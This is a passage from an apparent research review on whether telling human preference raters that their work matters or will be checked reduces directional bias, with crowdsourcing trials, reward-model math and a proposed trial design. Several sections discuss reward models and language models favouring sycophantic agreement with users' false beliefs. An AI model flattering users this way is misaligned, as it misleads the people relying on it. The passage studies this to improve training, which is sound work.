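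A rater can still search with a directional goal. The opponent of nuclear power may look up deaths at Chernobyl and stop there. An instruction to check the claims in both responses would probably be more useful than general permission to search. Searching is also little help in Buyl and colleagues' example of the tired user, where the rater has to weigh honesty against reassurance. Nvidia excludes requests for medical, legal or financial advice, which are some of the hardest cases, so we can learn little from its data about how raters handle them.

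Checking answers takes time, and raters paid per item earn less per hour when they do it. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) reports a study on Mechanical Turk that paid $0.01 per comparison. To earn $6 an hour, a rater would have to make a choice every six seconds, which is not enough time to read two answers. That study evaluated finished models rather than collecting training data, but it shows how little some researchers pay. For WebGPT, OpenAI paid contractors by the hour rather than by the task. An accountable person usually takes longer to decide, and hourly pay covers the extra time, while payment per item does not. The benefit of hourly pay is only an inference, though, because *WebGPT* reports no comparison between the two.

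Pay on Nvidia's project falls between these cases. Scale AI sets pay by project, skill and local living costs. Translated, the vendor for languages other than English, says active raters earn at least their local minimum wage. It also lets raters appeal against bad reviews and disciplinary measures, so reviews evidently have consequences. Neither vendor's description gives the time allowed per comparison.

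### Which differences matter most?

| Condition | Laboratory experiments | Documented rating practice | Likely change in the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early notice | Shortly before a few judgements | Possible at the start, but followed by up to hundreds of items | Weaker, unless the requester repeats it |
| Unknown views | A stranger | A requester with written priorities | Weaker, though conformity can help if the priorities reward accuracy |
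| Questions about reasoning | An interview | Comparison of labels, sometimes with short written reasons | Weaker |
| Alternative to accountability | Confidential answers | Work that is already under review | Weaker |
| Credible review with consequences | A certain interview, with little at stake | Checks on a small share of items, with income at stake | Unknown |
| A better strategy | Often none | Web search, criteria and specialist knowledge | Stronger for factual questions |
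| Time to think | No loss of pay for being slow | Hourly pay or payment per item | Weaker with payment per item |

The fourth row may matter most, because rewording the instructions cannot change it. Tetlock compared people who expected an interview with people whose answers nobody could trace. A requester's raters are all under review already, so the requester can only compare those who get an additional reminder with those who don't. The laboratory results therefore probably overstate what the reminder would add. Importance instructions may be less affected, since a rater under constant review may never have thought about the people who will use the system.

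A requester could cheaply remove several of the other weaknesses by repeating the notice, asking for reasons before the choice, and paying for the time that checking takes. The effect of having income at stake is harder to predict. It could make raters more careful than students who face only an awkward conversation, or better at guessing what the reviewer wants.

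## What happened when paid raters were told that their work mattered or would be checked?

In the trial that comes closest to testing these instructions, paid raters who were told that someone would review their work or that accuracy was important gave about as many correct answers as raters who were told neither. Other researchers found that explaining the purpose of a task led people to do more work, but not clearly better work. Raters changed their answers more when researchers trained them, asked them what other people would answer, or told them that they were teaching an AI system. No published trial appears to have given preference raters either instruction and then measured directional bias, so this evidence is indirect.

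### The nearest match to the two instructions

In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) hired people through an online labour market to do content analysis, which means answering set questions about what some material contains. The 2,055 people who finished answered five questions that the researchers could score. The researchers compared fourteen treatments, some of which only added a message while others changed the pay. They told one group of raters that someone would review their answers, and another that accuracy was important.

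Raters in the control group got an average of 2.08 of the five questions right. The review message changed the average by −0.05 (standard error 0.13, 95% interval about −0.30 to +0.20), and the appeal to accuracy changed it by −0.003 (standard error 0.14, 95% interval −0.28 to +0.27). The top of the review message's interval is equivalent to one more correct answer per 25 questions.

Two financial incentives did much better. Penalising raters for disagreeing with other raters added about 0.46 correct answers, and a payment rule called Bayesian truth serum added about 0.47. Both gains are more than twice the upper end of the interval for the review message.

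Other raters did better on the same questions when money was at stake, so the messages did not fail simply because the questions were too hard. Raters probably either didn't care more after reading the messages or learned nothing new from them, since people who work on such sites know that a requester can penalise poor work.

However, the schemes may have done something other than increase effort. Shaw and colleagues concluded that accuracy improved when they asked raters to think about their peers' responses and tied money to the request. If a question is ambiguous, thinking about how others will read it may lead a rater to the usual reading, and so to the answer the researchers counted as correct.

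Under Bayesian truth serum, each rater gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. The rule pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than raters predicted. The score for an answer includes the term

ln(share of raters who gave the answer / share that raters predicted)

If 40% of raters choose the true response about coal but raters expect only 25% to choose it, the true response scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 and the false one scores ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, even though most raters chose the false one. If raters had expected 45% to choose the true response, the false one would have scored higher. The rule can reward a true response that most raters reject, provided raters underestimate how many will choose it, whereas simply rewarding agreement favors any bias that most raters share. Few raters could work this out, so the gain may have come mostly from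 prompting them to think about other people.

Shaw and colleagues measured accuracy, and their raters had no obvious reason to want one answer over another. The results therefore provide little evidence about directional bias, which can fall while accuracy stays almost the same, as happened after the appeal for accuracy in Prior and colleagues' 2008 survey.

### Telling raters what the work is for

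An importance instruction can also explain the purpose of a task. Chandler and Kapelner (2012), in *Breaking Monotony with Meaning*, tried this with 2,471 raters in the United States and India, who did not know they were in an experiment. The raters clicked on the centre of every cell they could find in medical images. In a video, the researchers thanked one group and explained that scientists had more images than they could handle and needed help finding tumour cells. A control group was told only that they were marking "objects of interest". A third group was given the same description, but was also told that the researchers would discard their work.

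Everyone was told that it was important to click on the exact centre, so the tumour message added a purpose to an existing request for accuracy. Each image contained 90 cells and took about five minutes. Raters earned 10 cents for the first image and a cent less for each further one, down to 2 cents. The researchers measured quality as the share of cells that a rater clicked within two pixels of the centre.

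| | Discarded work | No purpose given | Tumour cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who labelled at least one image | 72.3% | 76.2% | 80.6% |
| Raters who labelled five or more | 34.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |
| Quality compared with no purpose, in percentage points | −7.2 | – | +0.7 |

Raters who were told the purpose of the work were more likely to start and to keep going, but they were not clearly more careful. The estimated effect was +0.7 points with a standard error of 1.7, so the true effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 4. American raters improved by 3.9 points and Indian raters got worse by 3.1, but neither change was statistically significant. The American gain became significant (p = 0.044) after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age and which images people had seen, so a small benefit for some raters is possible.

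Quality is also hard to compare because the message affected who stayed in the task. If it kept less careful people, their mistakes could hide an improvement among the others. Raters who had already labelled more than ten images were 14 points less accurate than they were at the start or than people who stopped earlier. The data can't fully separate tiredness from the possibility that the most prolific raters were always careless. Either way, a requester who motivates raters to do more comparisons may also collect more bad ones.

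Telling raters that nobody would use their work had a much clearer effect: they became less careful. Chandler and Kapelner suggest that these raters saw no reason to be careful when nobody would check. Their survey of people who finished the task fits this explanation. Raters whose work would be discarded did not describe the task as significantly less meaningful than the control group did, so a loss of meaning probably doesn't explain their carelessness.

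This may be the best sign in any of these trials that accountability affects paid raters. It also fits the idea that telling raters "We will review your choices" adds little when they already expect a review. Raters in the control group seem to have assumed that somebody might look at their work.

The trial could not show whether the tumour message also biased judgements. Someone who thinks a missed tumour could harm a patient may start clicking on anything that looks suspicious. The quality measure counted the cells a rater found, with no penalty for clicking on other things, so it would not have revealed this over-reporting. In preference rating, stressing the danger of bad health advice might likewise lead raters to favour the more alarming answer, whether or not it is correct.

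### When the purpose becomes a goal

Raters who know that their choices will shape an AI system may start choosing with that in mind. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a way to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects it. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. Participants responded to 24 proposals offering them between $1 and $6. The researchers told some participants that their responses would train an AI, and reminded them every round with a line of text and a picture of a webcam.

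In the first experiment (213 participants), people who believed they were training an AI rejected more unfair offers ($1 to $3). The reported test statistics imply a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. These participants expected to play against the AI later, so they might have been trying to get better offers for themselves.

The second experiment therefore added a group who learned that only other people would face the AI they trained. This group rejected unfair offers about as often as people who expected to face the AI themselves, and both groups rejected them more often than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. People thus gave up money to teach an AI something that would not benefit them, although the amount was small. Rejecting a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents, and only if the researchers drew that round for payment.

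*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported the same kind of change in behaviour across five studies. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and those who thought they were training an AI were consistently more likely to insist on a fair share.

An unfair offer has no objectively correct response, so these experiments do not show that people will misreport facts to train an AI. Part of the effect could also be due to accountability, because the control group did not see the webcam picture, which could have made the other participants feel watched. But the experiments do show that people may not treat a training task as a neutral request for their judgement.

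This is a serious problem for one of the most natural ways to tell raters that their work matters, "Your choices will train a system that people consult about their health." A rater who opposes nuclear power could read a similar sentence about energy as an invitation to warn the public. The requester wanted the rater to care more about avoiding mistakes, but has also given the rater a reason to want Response B to win. "People will rely on these labels being correct" might be safer because it emphasizes correctness, though nobody seems to have compared the two wordings.

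Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants how the AI would learn from their choices, and they suspect that participants would adapt their behaviour to any explanation they were given. If so, a requester who explains the training process in detail would help raters who want to influence it.

### Asking raters to think again

A requester can require raters to think more instead of relying on a message to encourage it. In *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, Duan, Ho and Yin (2022) showed raters short profiles of real criminal defendants, including their race, age and previous charges. Raters estimated each defendant's chance of committing another crime within two years, and the researchers knew what had happened. They ran the experiment twice, with 949 and 910 raters. The defendants' race was unrelated to reoffending in the first run, but Black defendants had reoffended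 more often in the second.

Every rater could earn up to five cents per case for accuracy. When a person did not reoffend, a rater who had estimated the risk at 75% earned about two and a half cents less than one who had estimated it at 25%. All the groups therefore had some reason to be accurate, and the trial tested what further deliberation would add.

Raters in three of the groups made an estimate, completed an extra step and then gave a final estimate. One group considered whether the opposite prediction might be right and picked out facts that supported it. Another judged an imaginary defendant who was identical except for race. The third group had to spend at least 15 more seconds on the case.

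None of these steps made raters significantly more accurate or more even-handed between Black and White defendants. Median accuracy stayed between about 47% and 58% in every group, which suggests that most raters found little in the profiles to help them. In the first run, there was also almost no racial bias to correct, since raters given no extra step predicted reoffending only 1.3 percentage points more often for Black defendants than for White defendants.

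Duan and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases on which Black and White raters in an earlier study had disagreed sharply, with each group judging defendants of its own race more leniently. This leniency could be a directional bias, if people want members of their own group to be innocent, or it could come from different beliefs about who reoffends. On these cases, the control group treated Black defendants considerably more harshly, despite the bonus for accuracy. The gap was significantly smaller among raters who saw a statistical model's prediction, which was built to treat both races alike, than among those who considered the opposite prediction or the imaginary defendant.

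The result is hard to reconcile with the capital punishment experiment, in which considering the opposite worked. One difference is that participants in that experiment could examine a study's methods, whereas a rater with six facts about a defendant can probably think of a reason for either prediction.

In the first run, raters who had to spend longer on a case predicted reoffending less often than the control group did (p = 0.049), but they were not significantly more accurate. The extra time changed which mistakes they made more than how many, as with the partisans who overcorrected in political surveys. The shift in predictions did not appear in the second run.

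Every rater had a bonus, so Duan and colleagues could not show what effect it had. Bonuses are also common in the 97 studies that Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026) reviewed in *Incentive-Tuning*, in which crowd workers made decisions with help from AI. Of the 88 papers that described the pay, 47 mentioned both a basic payment and a bonus. Researchers usually gave no reason for the amount, and Kaur and colleagues conclude that the field has only a fragmented understanding of how pay affects results.

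### Reducing the influence of raters' opinions

The trials with the most relevant outcome compare raters' labels with their opinions. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju (2019), in *Understanding and Mitigating Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, used the task described earlier, in which raters decide whether a statement about a disputed topic has biased wording. They tried to reduce the effect of strong opinions on the labels, for instance by making raters aware of their possible bias, and reported that this effect can be mitigated.

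Unlike an importance or accountability instruction, a reminder that people often mistake their own side's language for neutral language tells raters what error to look for. A rater told only that the work is important may read a statement about abortion twice and still think it is neutral. So even if the reminder worked, that would not show that telling raters their work matters or will be checked also works.

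Another approach is to ask raters about other people. In *Reducing Annotator Bias by Belief Elicitation* (2024), Democrats and Republicans judged statements and then said how they thought others would judge them. The two groups differed less in these beliefs than in their own judgements. The method doesn't require raters to give up their opinions. For example, an opponent of nuclear power can still prefer Response B while admitting that most people would find Response A more accurate.

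Together with the gains from Bayesian truth serum, this makes asking raters about other people look more promising than telling them to be careful. But Democrats and Republicans can agree without identifying what is true, since both may correctly predict that most people believe a myth. Simply showing raters what others have said is also risky. In a study by Duan and colleagues, raters who were told how most earlier raters had judged a defendant predicted reoffending more often than most of the other groups did, without becoming significantly more accurate.

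### What appraisal at work can add

Managers often have motives of their own when they rate their staff, such as avoiding an argument, rewarding a friend or making the team look successful. Research on performance appraisal therefore seems a natural place to look for evidence about accountability and directional bias, but when ratings change in that research, they may have become more accurate or only more or less favourable.

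Mero and Motowidlo's experiment with students dealt with both. The accuracy results are more useful for preference rating, because general generosity cancels out when a rater compares two responses. Suppose two employees deserve scores of 3 and 5, and a manager who expects to face them both gives them 4 and 6. Both scores are wrong, but the better employee still leads by two points. If the manager instead adds two and a half points only to the score of 3, because that employee is a friend, the order reverses. Only this selective favour resembles directional bias in preference labels.

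An instruction could make raters less generous to everyone but no less biased towards a friend. The average rating would look better to the company, but the ranking would still be wrong. The students in the experiment also had much less at stake than a manager who must keep working with the person they rate, so the students' gains in accuracy do not show that accountability can overcome a strong wish about who should rank first.

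### Changing the question or training the rater

Only one of these trials varied the instructions for making preference labels and measured how the labels changed. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare two routes taken by a vehicle in a simple delivery game. The vehicle lost one point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination.

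The researchers wanted labels that followed a particular rule, either choosing the route that had collected more points so far or choosing the one that showed better decisions. The two rules can produce different labels. For example, buying a lottery ticket that wins has a better outcome than buying one that loses, but buying a ticket at all may still have been a poor decision.

In the first test, people saw the relevant score next to each route but were not told to use it. With about 40 people in each group, this clearly moved the labels towards whichever rule the score reflected (p < 0.01). But a requester could not do this in practice, since anyone who already had the correct scores would not need raters.

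The researchers then taught people one of the rules, showed them how to apply it and let them practise with feedback. The ten people in each trained group followed their rule more closely than the ten in the control group. When other people learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged a new game about a spaceship, only the training about points carried over. People taught the rule about decisions found it harder to concentrate and to apply what they had learned. The researchers think the training had tired them, but the control group already followed that rule fairly closely, which left less room for improvement.

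Changing only the question had a smaller effect. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" With nine people per group, the question about outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards the points rule (p < 0.05), and the question about decision-making produced no significant shift. In a version of the game that included chance, a question written to encourage one rule significantly increased agreement with a different one.

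These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the tests treated each choice as independent even though a few people made dozens of choices each. The participants also had no reason to prefer either route, and following a rule about points is very different from accepting that a response one dislikes is more accurate. Even so, the results are a reason not to rely on an instruction whose effect nobody has checked. They also suggest testing whether practice with feedback reduces directional bias. For example, raters could be shown cases in which they applied a stricter standard to the side they oppose.

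### The missing comparison

Researchers already give accuracy and accountability instructions to people who compare AI responses, but apparently without testing their effects. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people recruited through Prolific evaluated language models' answers in four studies of the effects of structure, jargon, length and sycophancy. The researchers told everyone that "thoughtful and detailed justifications" were essential to the study's success, and that they could not accept submissions lacking detail or care.

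This text combines an importance instruction, an accountability instruction and a requirement to give reasons. Every participant received it, so the studies cannot show whether any part made a difference. Nvidia's projects have the same limitation, because all their raters had to explain their choices.

The warning that careless work would be rejected may well have produced longer explanations without reducing bias, because it included no instruction to be more critical of the answer raters liked. It could even have encouraged them to write whatever they thought the researchers wanted.

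The sycophancy study could have tested the effect of its warning by leaving it out for a random half of the participants and comparing how often each half preferred the flattering answer. Measuring directional bias would also have required asking the participants what they believed.

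## What would a change in the labels do to the reward model, and how could it be measured?

An instruction that makes raters more careful could make a reward model more biased. Careless votes push every comparison towards 50%, which hides part of any bias, and more of that bias may appear in the labels once raters pay attention. The reward model improves only if the instruction also helps raters recognise the better response or weakens their wish for a particular answer. A trial could separate these effects by swapping the stances of the two responses in each pair while keeping the difference in quality the same. It would need about 160 raters in each group to detect a small change.

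### A model of care and tilt

Liu and colleagues' model, in which a rater judges some items carefully and flips a coin on the rest, leaves out directional goals, but one extra term can add them. The extended version below is only an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to real labels. Let e be the share of items the rater judges carefully, b the tilt, and q the quality advantage of the response the rater favours, which is negative if that response is worse. Then:

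P(favoured response chosen) = e × logistic(q + b) + (1 − e) / 2

Suppose the favoured response is the false one about coal, with q = −1 and b = 1.5. A fully careful rater chooses it 62% of the time. With enough labels, the reward model learns only the log-odds of the final share of raters choosing that response, because its training data doesn't include e, q or b.

| What changes | e | q | b | Share choosing the false response | Learned log-odds |
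|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | −1 | 1.5 | 57% | +0.30 |
| More care only | 0.9 | −1 | 1.5 | 61% | +0.45 |
| More care, and errors easier to spot | 0.9 | −2 | 1.5 | 39% | −0.45 |
| More care and half the tilt | 0.9 | −1 | 0.75 | 44% | −0.22 |
| More care, spent on defending the favoured answer | 0.9 | −1 | 2 | 71% | +0.89 |

More care by itself increases the false response's advantage by half. Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows why:

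P − 1/2 = e × (logistic(q + b) − 1/2)

More care moves the preference rate further from 50%, but it cannot change which response is ahead. That depends on whether the tilt is larger than the quality gap. If the tilt were 0.5, the true response would already be ahead, and more care would widen its lead.

A requester who tracked only accuracy could miss the problem. Suppose the favoured response is the better one in half of all comparisons, by the same margin. If the instruction raises e from 0.6 to 0.9, the share of correct votes rises from 59% to 64%, but the entire gain comes from comparisons in which the rater already favoured the better response.

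In the earlier experiments, accountability most often made people take longer, which would raise e if the extra time reflects attention. The extra time would make q more negative only if raters used it to check facts. Accountability might lower b if raters heard about the review early and couldn't guess the reviewer's views, but it could raise b if raters bolstered their existing views or the reviewer was on their side.

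An importance instruction would probably raise e too. The appeal for accuracy in Prior and colleagues' 2008 survey seems more likely to have lowered b than raised e, since it reduced partisan bias but hardly changed the share of correct answers. But an instruction that describes what the AI system is for might raise b, if raters choose the answers they want the system to learn, as Treiman and colleagues' participants did.

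The model's weakest assumption is that inattentive raters flip a coin. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that raters' inconsistency was systematic and directional. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing random answers should not reverse a majority, except by chance when few people rated a prompt. Inattentive raters may instead use a shortcut or choose the answer they like. If so, rating more carefully could reduce bias as well as noise.

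### From votes to rewards

Shapira and colleagues worked out how a lean in raters' votes reaches the finished system. They consider prompts in which the user believes something false, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. A comparison between one of each is a mixed pair. Write P(y₁ ≻ y₀) for the chance that a rater picks the agreeing response y₁ over the correcting response y₀. The mixed-pair bias statistic B is the average log-odds over such pairs:

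B = average of ln[P(y₁ ≻ y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ ≻ y₀))]

The reward gap Δ is the average score of agreeing responses minus the average score of correcting ones:

Δ = average r(y₁) − average r(y₀)

If the Bradley–Terry formula can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, then B and Δ are equal. A lean of +0.45 in the votes would become a reward gap of 0.45. The proof holds however the responses are divided into two groups, for example into those that call nuclear power deadlier than coal and those that don't.

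Real reward models fit the votes imperfectly, so Shapira and colleagues also give a lower limit:

Δ ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs, and the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the reward gap could be up to 0.22 smaller than the lean in the votes. A lean of 0.45 would still show up in the reward gap, but a lean of 0.2 might not.

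Counting votes can favor a different kind of response than averaging log-odds does. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of these comparisons overall, but the average log-odds, B, is −0.09 because the absurd response's log-odds are so strongly negative. The reward model would therefore score corrections higher on average.

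### What optimisation adds

Training the language model against the reward can turn a small gap into a large change in behaviour. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues analyse, training multiplies each response's probability by exp(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards.

In the simplest case, all agreeing responses have one score and all correcting responses another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(βΔ), where Δ is the agreeing score minus the correcting score and β is the strength of optimization. If a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and β is 5, a reward gap of +0.45 raises its rate of agreement to 70%, while a gap of −0.22 lowers it to about 8%. Even a small majority in the labels matters at this strength. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that a shift in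 votes from 50% to 53% adds about 0.12 to the fitted reward difference, which would multiply the odds by 1.8 with β at 5.

Under weak optimisation, agreement rises by approximately βΔp(1 − p), where p is the share of responses that agreed before training. The rise is therefore small if the model almost never endorsed false claims before training.

Stronger optimisation gives more weight to the highest-scoring responses, which can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 99% of corrections score 0 and the other 1% score 10. Agreement has the higher average score, so weak optimisation increases it. At β = 1, the few excellent corrections outweigh the agreeing responses, and agreement falls. An instruction that helped raters recognise an outstanding correction might therefore do more good than one would expect from the gap in average reward.

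A developer could also correct the reward instead of the labels. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing it. In the simplest case, the penalty equals Δ. They proved that it works in theory but did not test it in training. The penalty requires software that can reliably detect agreement with a false claim, so the developer must already know which claims are false. For disputed questions, that is often what the requester hoped to learn from raters.

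### Do real reward models favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps in three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The prompts combined factual questions with pressure from the user, such as suggesting a wrong answer or objecting to the model's first answer and asking, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses with an instruction to support the user and 64 with an instruction to be accurate, then compared the average scores of the two sets.

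Responses that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher than corrections on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models usually favoured the correction, but on this minority of prompts they would push training towards the user's mistake.

The instruction to support the user could also have made the agreeing responses warmer or more confident, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some of the measured gap may therefore reflect tone rather than agreement.

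They then tested whether the gap predicted behaviour, using best-of-N selection. A language model writes N responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, the selected response agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap. They had measured the gaps on responses from a different language model, so the prediction did not rely on scoring the same text twice.

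This is good evidence that rewards affect behaviour, but it doesn't test whether raters' votes affect rewards, because the researchers had no votes on these prompts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured both labels and rewards in an experiment, and their results are a reason for caution about the second link. Training people to judge routes by points changed their labels as intended, but the reward functions learned from those labels performed comparatively poorly. Training people to judge the quality of decisions improved both the labels and the learned rewards.

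### When opposed raters cancel out

If half the raters want nuclear power to look dangerous and half want it to look safe, their biases cancel exactly when the two responses are equally good and the raters' tilts are equally strong. With a tilt of 1.5, each response gets 82% of the careful votes from the side that favors it and 18% from the other side, which averages to 50%.

Opposed biases still weaken the signal when one response is better. With q = −1 and e = 0.9, raters with no tilt would give the false response 29% of their votes. If half the raters have a tilt of 1.5 towards it and half have the same tilt against it, its share rises to 36%. The true response still wins, but its learned advantage falls from 0.89 to 0.56. With tilts of this size, the false response wins a majority only if more than about 78% of raters are tilted towards it.

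Opposing biases also cancel only if both sides judge the same kinds of items. If raters can choose their topics, people who worry about nuclear power may judge most of the comparisons about it. An instruction can also upset an existing balance. Suppose it halves the tilt of one side and has no effect on the other. If two responses are equally good, the one the unaffected side prefers would then receive 57% of careful votes instead of 50%. The instruction would have reduced the average directional bias among raters but created a bias in the reward model.

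A preference for agreeing with the user does not cancel in this way. It shifts votes towards one answer when the user says nuclear power is deadlier, and towards the other when the user says coal is. The two answers may come out even across the whole dataset. But the reward model scores each response together with its prompt, so it can learn to score agreement higher in both cases. Shapira and colleagues point out that this can happen even when the data cover both sides of an issue.

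The reward model usually has no information about the rater, so it can't learn to score answers according to what each rater wants. Hiring raters with varied politics can therefore reduce a political lean in the rewards, but it does little to reduce a tendency, shared by most raters, to favor answers that please the user.

### What ordinary accuracy checks miss

Developers often evaluate a reward model by the share of held-out comparisons in which it scores the chosen response higher. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how well damaged labels show up in this measure. Wu trained reward models of two sizes on HH-RLHF after swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 0% to 50% of the training pairs.

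Swapping 10% of labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The reward margin, the average score difference between chosen and rejected responses, was much more sensitive. Wu found that it halved with about 16% of labels swapped in the smaller model and 33% in the larger one. Swapping a label has twice the effect of replacing it with a coin flip, so these figures correspond to random choices on about a third and two-thirds of items. A change in raters' care might therefore barely affect accuracy but clearly affect the margin.

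The effect also depended on which labels were wrong. Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences almost destroyed the signal, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest differences left it mostly intact. Directional bias should also distort labels most on close pairs.

Wu also ran a best-of-N test with 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, using the reward model trained on the original labels as the judge. A model trained with half the labels swapped selected responses no better than random picking did, yet its own scores kept rising as N grew. A requester who compares instructions therefore needs a measure of quality that is independent of the reward model being tested.

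### A trial that separates care, quality and tilt

A trial would randomly assign raters to receive an accountability instruction, an importance instruction, both or neither. Raters would read any instructions before seeing the first item, because telling people later had no effect in Tetlock's experiments. Those who receive neither should read a neutral message of similar length. The accountability instruction should be true, so a reviewer should actually discuss some choices with raters.

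The four groups should judge the same comparisons. In their training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ensured this by replacing anyone they excluded for inattention or poor understanding with a new participant who judged the same pairs. Excluding people for those reasons would be risky here, because the instructions are supposed to change how attentive raters are. Exclusions could remove more people from one group than another and hide the effect, so the main analysis should keep everyone.

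#### Mirrored pairs

Each comparison would come in two versions with opposite stances but the same quality gap. One might set a sound defence of nuclear power against a flawed attack on it, and the other a sound attack against an equally flawed defence. Let g be the size of the quality gap. For a careful rater who opposes nuclear power, the log-odds of choosing the attack are:

- b − g when the attack is flawed
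- b + g when the attack is sound

The average of the two log-odds is the tilt, b, and half their difference is the quality gap, g. For example, if the log-odds are 0.5 and 2.5, b is 1.5 and g is 1. An instruction that makes raters better at spotting flaws would increase g, while one that reduces directional bias would lower b.

*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) used a similar design to measure sycophancy in language models. It added a remark such as "I think it's A" or "I think it's not A" to otherwise identical prompts, and took the logarithm of the ratio between the model's rates of choosing A. The method needs no correct answers, because only the user's stated opinion differs. In one test, models chose the better of two responses, as AI judges do when they replace human raters. All six models leaned towards the user's opinion on average. A plain instruction not to be sycophantic was unreliable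 and made some models more sycophantic, so we shouldn't assume that an instruction to human raters works as intended.

Reversing a response is harder than reversing a user's remark, because the true answer about coal has no equally true opposite. Researchers could write about invented studies, keeping the methods the same and changing the results, as Lord and colleagues did with capital punishment. They could also pair a question whose true answer pleases one side with a question whose true answer pleases the other. People with no strong opinion on the subject should first confirm that the quality gaps are equal.

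Each rater should see only one version of a pair, since someone who saw both might notice the purpose. The researchers would also need to know raters' opinions, preferably from a separate survey some weeks before the task. Asking just before the task could remind raters of their loyalties, and asking afterwards could pick up effects of the instruction. The user's stance should vary independently of the rater's, so that the researchers can distinguish raters' preference for their own views from a wish to please the user.

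#### Repeated items

Researchers can't distinguish a change in tilt from a change in care using mirrored pairs alone. If b is 1.5 and g is 1, raters who are careful on 60% of items will appear to have a tilt of 0.71. Raising that figure to 90% increases the apparent tilt to 1.23, although the raters' wishes haven't changed. If researchers know e, they can correct for this by subtracting (1 − e)/2 from each observed share and dividing the result by e.

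Showing raters some items twice gives an estimate of e. If attentive raters are almost perfectly consistent, as Liu and colleagues assume, their formula implies that a rater's two answers will match 79% of the time when e is 0.6 and 94% when it is 0.9. The repeated items should cover neutral subjects and have a clear winner, so that a mismatch probably reflects carelessness.

Repeating ordinary comparisons would give a misleading estimate of how often raters are careful. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of answers to their own questions after three days. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better, but 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Putting 68% into the formula would imply that these people were careful on only 37% of items, but many of the choices were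 probably close, and attentive people changed their minds. The sample is also too small to support firm conclusions about other raters.

Written reasons would be a poor substitute for these measures. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then, in 200 cases, presented the rejected response as the one they had chosen. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps, and their justifications were about as long as those for real choices.

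#### A reward model for each group

The researchers would then train a reward model on each group's labels and test it on mirrored pairs it had not seen. The average score difference in favour of one stance measures the model's lean, and half the change in that difference between the two versions of a pair measures its sensitivity to quality. The ratio of lean to sensitivity depends little on how careful the raters are. In the example above, it is 1.5 for perfectly careful raters, 1.6 when e is 0.9 and 1.7 when e is 0.6.

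A reward model trained on labels from a group with equal numbers from both sides may show no lean even though every rater is biased, so the researchers should also train separate models on each side's labels. They should repeat the training several times with different random starting points, since runs may differ by chance. With several runs per condition, Wu could detect even a 10% label swap that barely changed accuracy.

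Min and colleagues' method for tracing harmful labels could help explain any difference between the groups. In a test on 15,000 comparisons, they changed about 4% of labels to favour sycophantic responses. The method ranked a changed label as more harmful than an unchanged one 71% of the time. It is therefore too unreliable to judge individual labels, but it could show whether a bias in the reward model comes mainly from comparisons in which raters' wishes conflicted with quality. The method works best when the trusted examples closely resemble the training data, so the trial's mirrored pairs would be a good source of them.

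### How many raters would it take?

Suppose that without an instruction, raters choose the favoured response 62% of the time when it is the worse one, and that an instruction lowers this to 58%. For fully careful raters, that is a fall in tilt of about 0.17, or roughly a ninth of the 1.5 in the example. The usual formula for comparing two shares gives the number of labels needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

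The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With shares of 0.62 and 0.58, n is about 2,350.

This assumes that the labels are independent, but labels from the same rater tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation ρ measures how alike they are. It is 0 if a rater's labels are no more alike than labels from different people, and 1 if all of a rater's labels are the same. With m labels per rater, the required number of labels is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If each rater provides 50 labels and ρ is 0.05, this factor is 3.45, so each group needs about 8,100 labels from about 162 raters.

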